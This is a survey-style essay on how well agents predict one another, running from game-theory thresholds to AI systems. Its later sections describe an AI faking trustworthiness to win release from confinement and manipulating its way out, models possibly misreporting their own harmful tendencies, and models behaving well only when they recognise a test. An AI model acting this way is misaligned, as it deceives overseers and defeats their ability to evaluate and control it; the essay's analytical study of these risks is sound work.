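These results support the ranking view if the gap is large enough and the match is long enough. They also show that an agent can be far ahead without gaining anything. But counting states makes the required gap look larger than it is for ordinary computers, because a computer with only 100 bits of memory can be in 2^100 states, and a laptop has billions of bits. The predictor needs about enough memory to store the opponent's loop.

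### Reasoning one level deeper

*Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Guan, Maity and colleagues, 2020) simulates a conflict between agents that differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other. A pursuer tries to catch an evader before it reaches one of two exits. Both move at the same speed on an 18-by-18 grid, where random gusts of wind can push them off course and into obstacles.

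The researchers ranked the agents by level of reasoning. A level-0 agent moves at random, apart from avoiding immediate crashes. A level-1 agent makes the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 agent makes the best response to a level-1 opponent, and so on. The researchers then had agents of different levels play 1,500 games against a level-2 opponent:

| Agent's level | Pursuer's wins against a level-2 evader | Evader's wins against a level-2 pursuer |
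|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| 6 | 51.1% | 53.1% |

Both agents did best at level 3, one level above their opponent. The theory predicts this because a level-3 strategy is by definition the best response to a level-2 strategy. Reasoning further did not help, since a level-6 agent prepares for a level-5 opponent but faces a level-2 one. But with 1,500 games, chance could easily produce differences of up to about 3.5 percentage points, so the small drop after level 3 is weak evidence by itself.

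In one game, a level-3 evader headed for the right exit until the level-2 pursuer moved to block it, then escaped through the left one. But deeper reasoning helped only a little overall. A level-3 pursuer knows a level-2 evader's strategy exactly, but won only about 4 percentage points more games than a level-2 pursuer. Knowing an opponent's strategy exactly helps little if wind, obstacles or a lack of speed prevents the predictor from using that knowledge.

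The agents also had to estimate each other's level from their movements. Guan and colleagues found that higher levels were harder to estimate because agents at those levels often make the same move. For the same reason, a wrong estimate did little harm.

In other situations, overestimating an opponent can be harmful. In *Between Prudence and Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that reason about each other's thoughts to different depths. When the depth suited the situation, agents could deceive others and were reasonably sceptical themselves. When they reasoned too deeply, they became paranoid and lost trust and reward. Suppose Paul offers to share a client because he is short of time. If Nadia assumes that he expects her to suspect a trick and has planned a second trick around her suspicion, she may turn down a good offer. The simulation shows that this can happen,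 but not how often it happens between people.

### When erratic behaviour helps

An agent that can't randomise properly may still try to break its habits. According to *Diagonalization*, an erratic agent takes more work to predict, because the predictor needs more samples before its predictions are reliable. If Paul has worked out that Nadia always asks for a second quote, she can upset his plans by signing the first one.

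A commenter on the post pointed out that this works only against an opponent with a partial model, because an opponent with a complete model will have foreseen the erratic action and may have provoked it. Habryka agreed.

The commenter recommended that an agent in this position do less, stick to a protocol and avoid unfamiliar situations. Hackers exploit computers by pushing them into unusual states, and fraudsters persuade employees to break the rules. Suppose Nadia might react to Paul's requests in ten ways, one of which would cost her the job. If he can predict her perfectly, he can look for the request that produces that reaction. If she only says "no" or "send me the form", he has just two reactions to choose from.

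Randomising with a hidden coin is different from behaving erratically, because a complete model of Nadia would predict her sudden impulses but not the result of a coin she hasn't yet tossed. The coin protects her only if she can accept the consequences of every action it might select.

### Predictability when both sides can gain

Unpredictability is worth much less when agents have something to gain from each other. Hubáček and colleagues illustrate this by adding two options, "cooperate" and "punish", to matching pennies. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points. A player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 6 for that round, but the partner can then punish, which leaves the betrayer with at most −3 in every later round.

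Both players can cooperate in every round except the last, in which they play ordinary matching pennies. A player who betrays the other gains 3 points at once but loses at least 3 later, so betrayal can't raise either player's total. In a 100-round match, each player needs only one random bit, compared with 100 in ordinary matching pennies. Each can predict the other perfectly for the first 99 rounds, and neither wants to prevent this.

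This arrangement works because each player can see what the other has done and punish it. If agents meet only once, they have to rely on predicting each other before they act.

### The threshold in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the clear box and its $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right with probability q whichever choice the agent makes. The expected winnings, conditional on each choice, are

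one box: q × $1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box has the higher conditional expected value if the predictor's accuracy, q, is above 0.5005, a skill score of just 0.001 against a coin toss. At 60% accuracy, an agent that takes one box can expect $600,000, while one that takes both can expect $401,000.

The threshold is low because the prizes are very unequal. If the clear box contained $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the agent values each additional dollar equally.

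A predictor's overall accuracy can be misleading here. Suppose nine people in ten take one box, and the predictor always expects one box. It will be right 90% of the time, but it will fill the opaque box whatever anyone does, so taking both boxes is better. Taking one box is better only if the predictor's chance of filling the opaque box is more than 0.1 percentage points higher for people who take one box than for people who take both.

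A causal decision theorist would reject the conclusion even if the predictor were always right. The contents of the opaque box are fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. On this view, using conditional expected value means counting a choice as good because it is evidence of a full box, even though the choice does nothing to fill the box. The theorist could still want to become someone who takes only the opaque box, if the change happened before the prediction and could affect it.

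### The threshold in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose that A and B each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. B predicts what A will do and copies the prediction, so B cooperates if it expects A to cooperate and otherwise defects. If B is right with probability q, A's expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

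defect: 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

A does better by cooperating if 3q is greater than 5 − 4q, which is true when q is more than 5/7, or about 71%. This accuracy is a skill score of about 0.43 relative to a coin toss.

| B's accuracy in reading A | A's payoff from cooperating | A's payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
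| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A's incentive to cooperate depends on how well B reads A, and A's own skill at reading B doesn't appear in the calculation. Suppose Nadia, as A, knows for certain that Paul will do whatever he predicts she will do. If he predicts correctly only 60% of the time, she will do better by defecting, however well she understands him.

A has less reason to cooperate when B makes mistakes, and B's mistakes about defection matter more than its mistakes about cooperation. If c is the chance that B cooperates when A cooperates, and d is the chance that B cooperates when A defects, then A does better by cooperating if 3c is greater than 1 + 4d. If B never cooperates when A defects, B only has to cooperate more than a third of the time when A cooperates. But if B cooperates half the time when A defects, A has no reason to cooperate even if B always cooperates in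 return.

The causal decision theorist's objection applies here too. If B has already made its move, A gets more by defecting, whatever that move was. The thresholds are less controversial if A's choice, or its way of choosing, is settled first and B's reading of it determines B's move.

B also has no obvious reason to copy the move it predicts A will make, since B gets more by defecting whatever A does. B has a reason to copy reliably only if A can tell that it will and would treat B differently otherwise. Each agent's incentive to cooperate therefore depends on how well the other can predict it, and cooperation can fail if only one of them predicts well.

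### Gauthier's partly transparent agents

In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A "straightforward maximiser" always takes the largest payoff available, whereas a "constrained maximiser" cooperates with those it believes will also cooperate. Constrained maximisers would do better if everyone's disposition were perfectly visible, because others would cooperate only with them, but straightforward maximisers would do better if dispositions were invisible.

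Gauthier thought that real people are in between, or "translucent". Others can judge their dispositions by more than guesswork, but not with certainty. Suppose that a fraction r of the population is constrained. Let p be the chance that two constrained agents recognise each other and cooperate, and let e be the chance that a straightforward agent passes as constrained and exploits its partner. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected results are

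constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)e

straightforward: 1 + 4re

Constrained agents do better if p/e is greater than 2 + (1 − r)/(2r), where p is how often constrained agents recognise each other, e is how often straightforward agents succeed in exploiting them, and r is the fraction of the population that is constrained. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than 2.5 times e, so if constrained agents recognise each other 80% of the time, straightforward agents must succeed in exploiting them less than 32% of the time. If only a tenth is constrained, p must be more than 6.5 times e.

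Gauthier's agents choose a disposition before they meet anyone, and that disposition affects how others treat them. This answers part of the causal objection, but critics can still ask why a rational agent would stick to its disposition once its partner has cooperated. An agent could also do even better by only appearing constrained. Gauthier replied that constrained agents need to become good at detecting others' dispositions.

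His formula gives everyone the same chances of recognising others and of being recognised. Two agents of unequal ability may need separate figures. If Nadia is good at telling whether Paul is trustworthy but he cannot tell whether she is, he has a reason to be trustworthy and she does not.

### Bargaining with a system that people can't read

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has argued that people could not read a far more capable system well enough to bargain with it. He imagines people who have locked up an AI that wants only to make paperclips, and who offer to release it if it will later give them half of the universe it can reach.

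Let c be the chance that people release a system that will keep the bargain, and d the chance that they release one that will break it. If the system keeps the bargain, it gets half of everything once released, so its expected share is c/2. If it breaks the bargain, it gets everything, so its expected share is d. The system therefore has a reason to keep its word only if c is more than twice d. If people judge honest and dishonest systems equally well, they have to be right more than two thirds of the time.

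Soares thinks c and d would be almost equal, because people would be guessing what a mind they barely understand will do in the distant future, and a dishonest system could offer them every argument that an honest one could. The system would have some reason to make itself readable, but a stronger reason to seem readable while planning to cheat. It might include features that other advanced minds could recognise and people could not, so that it could cooperate with those minds and still betray the people who released it. Soares also expects that such a system would manipulate its way out without any bargain. He argues that anyone who could verify its promise could probably build a system that helps people without being paid.

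On this argument, a capable agent may profit from being predictable, as in the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is weaker than the agent, but people can't predict the system well enough to make honesty profitable for it. Unlike Vinge's principle, the argument doesn't require every move the system makes to be unpredictable, because people might predict nearly everything it does while it is locked up and still fail to predict the one choice that matters.

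### What partial reading could support

A defender of the partial view can reply that a small amount of skill could support a small bargain. If people ask for a share s of the universe instead of half, the system has a reason to keep its word when (1 − s) × c is greater than d. For a share of 1%, c has to be only about 1% greater than d.

Soares considers this reply even for a request as small as a single star system, which he estimates is about 10^−24 of the reachable resources. He thinks a superintelligence could examine how people had made their decision and become confident enough, even at such extreme odds, that they had failed to detect its plans. His answer depends on the system being so far ahead that it can judge people's blind spots almost perfectly.

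He also points out that a system's incentive to be honest depends on how well people can judge that particular system, not on their average accuracy. A bank that catches 90% of forged cheques will not deter a forger who knows that his kind of forgery gets through. Similarly, even if people distinguish honest systems from dishonest ones much better than chance overall, a system that knows it can fool them has no reason to be honest.

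But the threshold depends on the payoffs, which people can sometimes change. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deposit that cut A's reward for betrayal from 5 to 4 would lower the accuracy B needs from 71% to 67%. Agents can also divide a large bargain into small steps and stop after the first betrayal, as long as the weaker agent keeps the power to stop. Alternatively, they can agree to follow a simple contract whose workings they both understand, provided the stronger agent can't escape it.

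The weaker agent may be able to ignore some of what the stronger one shows it. A commenter on *Diagonalization* argued that even a "big" agent doesn't control all the reasoning about it, because others can choose what to reason about. Paul can ignore Nadia's assurances if he can work out from her contract that she would lose more than she gained by cheating him. This helps only if he knows what she wants and hasn't overlooked any of her options.

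To learn how well people can predict more capable systems, researchers would have to test agents that have a reason to deceive. Zhou and colleagues could forecast whether a model would answer a question correctly, but the models gained nothing by misleading the forecasters. Researchers could run a prisoner's dilemma in which the more capable agent, A, earns the payoffs and can talk to B before choosing. They would vary the gap in ability, the stakes, and whether B could see A's past choices or examine A's internal workings. They would also train some versions of A to fool B.

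For each version of A, the researchers would measure how often B trusted it when it was going to cooperate (c) and when it was going to defect (d). If the two rates became almost equal as the gap in ability grew, no matter what B could see, Soares's argument would be right about that range of ability. If 3c stayed above 1 + 4d in some domains, even against an A trained to deceive, partial prediction would be enough for cooperation there. If 3c stayed above 1 + 4d only when B could examine A's internal workings, access would matter more than the gap in ability.

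## How the balance shifts as one system gains capability

Nadia and Paul change little from year to year, so their balance of prediction changes slowly. An AI system can change a great deal with a single release, while the people who deal with it stay much the same. A careful measurement of the balance between them may therefore be out of date within a year.

### Loewith's map

In *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, Loewith (2025) sees AI as the latest of many things people have evolved alongside, including domesticated animals, food plants and tools. People have generally been better at predicting these things than the things have been at predicting people. AI may become the first exception by predicting people's thoughts, feelings and plans better than people can predict it.

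Loewith classifies degrees of prediction, from prediction by rules up to a speculative ability to read minds. She uses these degrees to plot people's ability to predict AI against AI's ability to predict people, and places past, present and possible future relationships on the resulting map. In her view, people currently have the advantage, but AI systems may come to match or out-predict them. She also hypothesises that mutual prediction helps determine the kind of relationship two parties have, how power is divided between them and how stable the arrangement is.

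These claims are about what may happen, and a map can't show that it will. A map that plots each relationship as a single point also hides differences between domains. Nadia and Paul's average scores would put them at parity, even though she leads in budget meetings and he leads in hiring.

### Four ways that capability changes the balance

A system that gains capability may get better at predicting people because it models them better or collects more data on them. It may also become harder for people to predict, either because its behaviour is more complex and harder to represent or because it notices when someone is predicting it.

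Suppose Nadia's office uses an AI assistant, and both the old and new versions can see her last 50 purchases. The old version learns that she usually chooses the cheapest supplier. The new one also learns that she pays more after a late delivery, so it has a better model of her and predicts her better from the same records. Results from Maia and Centaur, two models trained on human choices, showed that this kind of improvement can depend more on training than on general ability, so a more capable version won't always predict her better.

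More data can improve a system's predictions even if the system is no more intelligent. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines a company called Omniscience that gives everyone an electronic companion to talk to. Its central AI combines what it learns about each customer into a model of the whole society, including who influences whom, and can predict which ideas and products will spread. Capability and data can reinforce each other, since people will tell more to a more useful companion.

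Hibbard also uses Omniscience to show how a system can become too complex for people to represent. A passenger in a self-driving car knows about the streets, the traffic and much else, so her model of the world includes the car's. The Omniscience AI's model of society is too complex for anyone to hold in mind, and Hibbard compares understanding it to finding the square root of a billion-digit number without pen and paper. The head of the company can't give the AI detailed guidance, so he tells it to maximise profits. He can still predict that it will favour the company, but not which actions it will take.

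A larger model of the world may change an agent's behaviour, though it doesn't always make that behaviour more complex, as the polynomial example showed. *more on predicting agents* suggests that an agent would change its goals as its understanding grew, if only to stay unpredictable to opponents. A commenter replied that an agent has little reason to replace its goals, because it would then stop pursuing the old ones, and that better beliefs could change its behaviour a lot even if its goals stayed the same. In either case, an observer may have to relearn the agent's habits.

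An agent can also work out that another agent is predicting it. In Hibbard's example, an agent playing matching pennies has an accurate model of the game, and the model implies that it will lose whichever side it chooses. The agent can infer that its opponent is predicting it and start choosing at random. A long losing streak would be enough evidence, since 20 losses in a row have only about a one-in-a-million probability of happening by chance.

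Partial prediction is harder to notice than perfect prediction. An opponent who predicts correctly 60% of the time will win about 60 rounds out of 100, but a player choosing at random would lose at least that many about 3% of the time. A modest predictor may therefore go undetected, and so keep its advantage, for a long time.

### When competence makes behaviour more regular

Greater capability can also make a system easier to predict, just as an adult's answers to simple sums are easier to predict than a child's. An accountant who knows the tax rules, for example, will find an AI system easier to predict as it gets better at applying them.

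A commenter on *more on predicting agents* pointed out that this works only within narrow domains. Mathematics lessons make people predictable when they do sums, and laws are meant to make them predictable when they have a dispute, but no training makes people predictable in everything. The effect also requires that a task have only one or a few right answers and that the observer know them. The same gain in capability could therefore make a system easier to predict in bookkeeping, where greater skill leaves fewer ways to fill in a ledger, and harder to predict in strategy, where it may reveal more ways to win a client.

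### A contest for memory

In most of the games considered so far, winning a round didn't make a player any better at the next one. Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, simulated a contest in which it does. Two programs, a predictor that tries to match and an evader that tries not to, repeatedly play matching pennies with 0 and 1 for heads and tails. The version of the simulation printed in his 2015 book works as follows:

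1. Each program has a table that records what its opponent did after particular sequences of recent moves, going back up to four rounds.
2. It uses the table to guess the opponent's next choice.
3. The loser of each round normally gives eight table entries to the winner, so its memory shrinks and the winner's grows.
4. Each program makes a random choice about once in every 100 rounds.
5. If a program's table contains nothing relevant, it chooses 0.

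The two programs started with memory tables of equal size, each about a fifth of the maximum. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the memory and the other never recovered. An early lead, perhaps due to luck, can therefore become permanent when winning also makes the winner more capable.

Hibbard writes in the code's comments that the loser can recover if the programs choose at random more often, or if a program with nothing relevant in its table chooses at random instead of playing 0. In the second case, the loser wins half its rounds, however much its opponent remembers, and regains some memory with each win. He adds that rapid growth in the total amount of memory also prevents a takeover. This is probably because a program with a full table takes nothing when it wins, which gives the loser time to refill its own.

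One side's total victory therefore depends partly on how badly the other plays after losing its memory. Always choosing 0 is about the easiest strategy to predict, and the loser could have protected itself by flipping a coin for each choice. The simulation is most relevant to conflicts where choosing at random would do too much harm, as when a business decides which products to make.

Hibbard also proved that either side can eventually win every round if it has enough extra computing power to simulate all its possible opponents. This is close to Brand and Dowe's result about programs that work through lists of opponents. In the simulation, a much smaller difference could decide the contest if the winner kept gaining resources.

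### How large a lead has to be

In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023, translated from a 2018 Japanese paper), Takahashi argues that a slight lead in prediction doesn't guarantee a practical advantage. He considers agents that control similar physical resources, so that success depends more on predicting one another. An agent can use a prediction only if it sees further ahead than both its rival's reaction time and the communication delays on each side.

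The computing power needed to look further ahead grows quickly. If a rival has 20 options at each step, there are 400 possible sequences of two steps and 8,000 of three. With 1,000 times as much computing power, an agent that checks every sequence could look only about 2.3 steps further ahead. Takahashi concludes that an agent would need "overwhelming superiority at exponential scales" to be sure of an advantage.

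Ziems and colleagues estimated how much computing power it would take to predict survey answers slightly better, and their estimate fits this argument. But a predictor that has learned its rival's habits doesn't need to check every sequence. Takahashi is also discussing an advantage secure enough to withstand any attack. A much smaller advantage is enough to make a profit, because small gains from partial prediction add up over many rounds.

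Takahashi allows one exception, in which an agent gains a temporary lead by chance and might use it to secure better technology or more resources before its rivals catch up. Similarly, small early gains can become permanent in Hibbard's simulation. But Takahashi assumes that new technology spreads to rivals after a time, whereas the loser in Hibbard's simulation gets weaker with every loss. Which assumption is closer to the truth for AI depends on how quickly competitors can copy an advance.

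### Asking a model what it will do

People could predict a more capable system more easily if it could describe in advance what it would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well language models predict their own behaviour. Its nine tests covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, and giving up a correct answer when a user disagrees. The study included six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models, and ran each frontier model with and without step-by-step reasoning.

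Each test measured how often a model did something under different conditions, such as how often it gave up correct answers in each of 23 academic subjects. The model also estimated these rates, and the test calculated the correlation between the model's estimates and the measurements. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means the estimates don't follow the rates at all.

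| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answers about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answers about itself, given its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Its answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
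| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The average of other models' answers was more accurate than either, though averaging also removes some random error. A single model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The answers seem to reflect roughly how AI assistants behave, but little of how they differ from one another.

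Llama 3.3 is the clearest example of a model that other models predicted better than it predicted itself. When the researchers asked which academic subjects Llama 3.3 was good at, the five other models' answers had correlations of between 0.29 and 0.50 with its real scores, while its own answers had a correlation of 0.07. This was an extreme case, and on average the models predicted themselves and one another about equally well.

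Frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves than smaller models were. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, their correlations were 0.02 higher when they had only a description of the situation. The margin of error ran from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so the study may have missed a small improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that frontier models are instead better at predicting AI assistants in general, but their evidence is weak. When asked about AI agents in general and shown the exact questions, small models averaged 0.30, while frontier models averaged 0.34 with reasoning and only 0.17 without it.

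Given only a description, the models also estimated that they would do something harmful less often than AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points. The experiments could not fully determine whether the models didn't know how they would behave or deliberately misreported it.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour can improve its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changes the behaviour. Researchers trained several models to predict how much their answers depended on whether "yes" or "no" was the agreeable reply. After training, that dependence shifted by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 and 5 points in Google's Gemma. The improvement in prediction did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

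The best predictor in the table is the average of what other models did, which people can also calculate when a new model appears, without consulting that model. Its accuracy varied widely between tests. The correlation was 0.89 for choosing wrong answers that earned more points and 0.83 for accuracy in academic subjects. For breaking the airline's rules it was −0.09, although that figure comes from only seven conditions per model.

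This method also gives little sign that capability makes models harder to predict. Its average correlation was 0.56 for small models, 0.61 for frontier models with reasoning and 0.47 for frontier models without it.

### Models that recognise a test

Some frontier models behaved so consistently in Blandfort and Pawar's tests that there was no variation to predict. In scenarios that gave a model a motive for blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did none of these things in 480 trials each, with or without reasoning.

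These models may have become reliably well behaved, in which case greater capability has made them more predictable. Or they may have behaved well because they recognised the tests, which the researchers say their controls can't detect. In that case, their perfect record would be a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere.

Recognising a test in this way is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The run shows that training can raise the rate a great deal, but not how often released models recognise tests.

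The effect on predictions depends on how much the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Suppose a model lies to users 10% of the time in ordinary use, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 7.9%, and if it recognises 90%, they will measure 1%. They could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised a test.

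Researchers often look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. That may be getting harder, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable.

### Three domains and three dates

Suppose the AI assistant in Nadia's office gets a new version every year. It predicts her choices, and she predicts its recommendations, in three domains. The table gives their skill scores, with a baseline of 50%.

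| Domain | Predictor | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Assistant | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Purchases | Nadia | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hiring | Assistant | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Hiring | Nadia | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expense claims | Assistant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Expense claims | Nadia | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The assistant overtakes Nadia on purchases in year 2, because she buys something almost every day and it can learn from each order. She hires only a few people a year, so the assistant takes longer to learn how she chooses them. It overtakes her on hiring in year 4, when the new version also starts weighing so many details of each application that she finds it harder to predict.

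With expense claims, by contrast, Nadia overtakes the assistant as a predictor because it becomes more competent. The first version makes odd mistakes that she can't foresee. By year 3, the assistant applies the company's rules almost perfectly, and she knows the rules, so she can predict its decisions. It predicts hers less accurately, because she sometimes lets a small breach pass.

Averaged over the three domains, Nadia leads by about 0.13 in year 1 and 0.03 in year 3, and the assistant leads by 0.1 in year 4. The average lead switches to the assistant in year 4, but by then the assistant has been ahead on purchases for two years, and Nadia is still ahead on expense claims.

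A reversal can be temporary. If the company stopped giving the assistant Nadia's purchase records, the assistant's advantage in predicting her purchases might shrink as her habits changed. A new version of the assistant could also handle expense claims differently, and Nadia would have to relearn how it handles them.

### One reversal or many

The evidence so far suggests that the advantage in prediction reverses separately for different situations and kinds of prediction, rather than all at once. Training on human choices improved predictions most in the kinds of situation it covered. Other models' behaviour was an excellent guide to a new model's behaviour in some of Blandfort and Pawar's tests but useless in another. People can also predict whether a model will succeed at a task without predicting how it will do it, so they may keep an advantage in one kind of prediction after losing it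 in another.

Some changes could still affect many domains at once. A system like Omniscience would collect data on nearly everything its users do. Better general ability helped models predict people in unfamiliar situations, and a system that notices when it is being predicted might do so in any domain. If several of these changes happened at the same time, many separate reversals could occur so close together that they looked like one.

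None of these studies measured prediction in both directions for the same people and systems over several releases. *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* is a starting point. Brockbank and Vul had pairs of people play each other for 300 rounds, so every round tested how well each player predicted the other. The players exploited some patterns in each other's moves but missed many others.

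Researchers could repeat such a test with people and AI systems, in ten domains instead of one game, each time a new version came out. Both sides would state a forecast before each choice. The researchers could also test each effect of capability separately:

- To test whether a new version models people better, they would give it and the old version the same records of each person.
- To test the effect of data, they would give the same version more records.
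- To test whether its behaviour has become harder to represent, they would let people study the same number of past choices from each version.
- To test the effect of noticing, they would tell the system in half the trials that someone was predicting it.

If the balance reversed generally, it would shift from people to the system in nearly every domain within a release or two. If it reversed separately in each domain, the changes would be spread over many releases, and people would stay ahead or regain the lead in some domains.

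The tests would have to be large. With 100 forecasts in each direction, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.1 between two skill scores. With 1,000, a difference that large would probably be real. Researchers with small samples might see the balance reverse more than once when nothing had changed.
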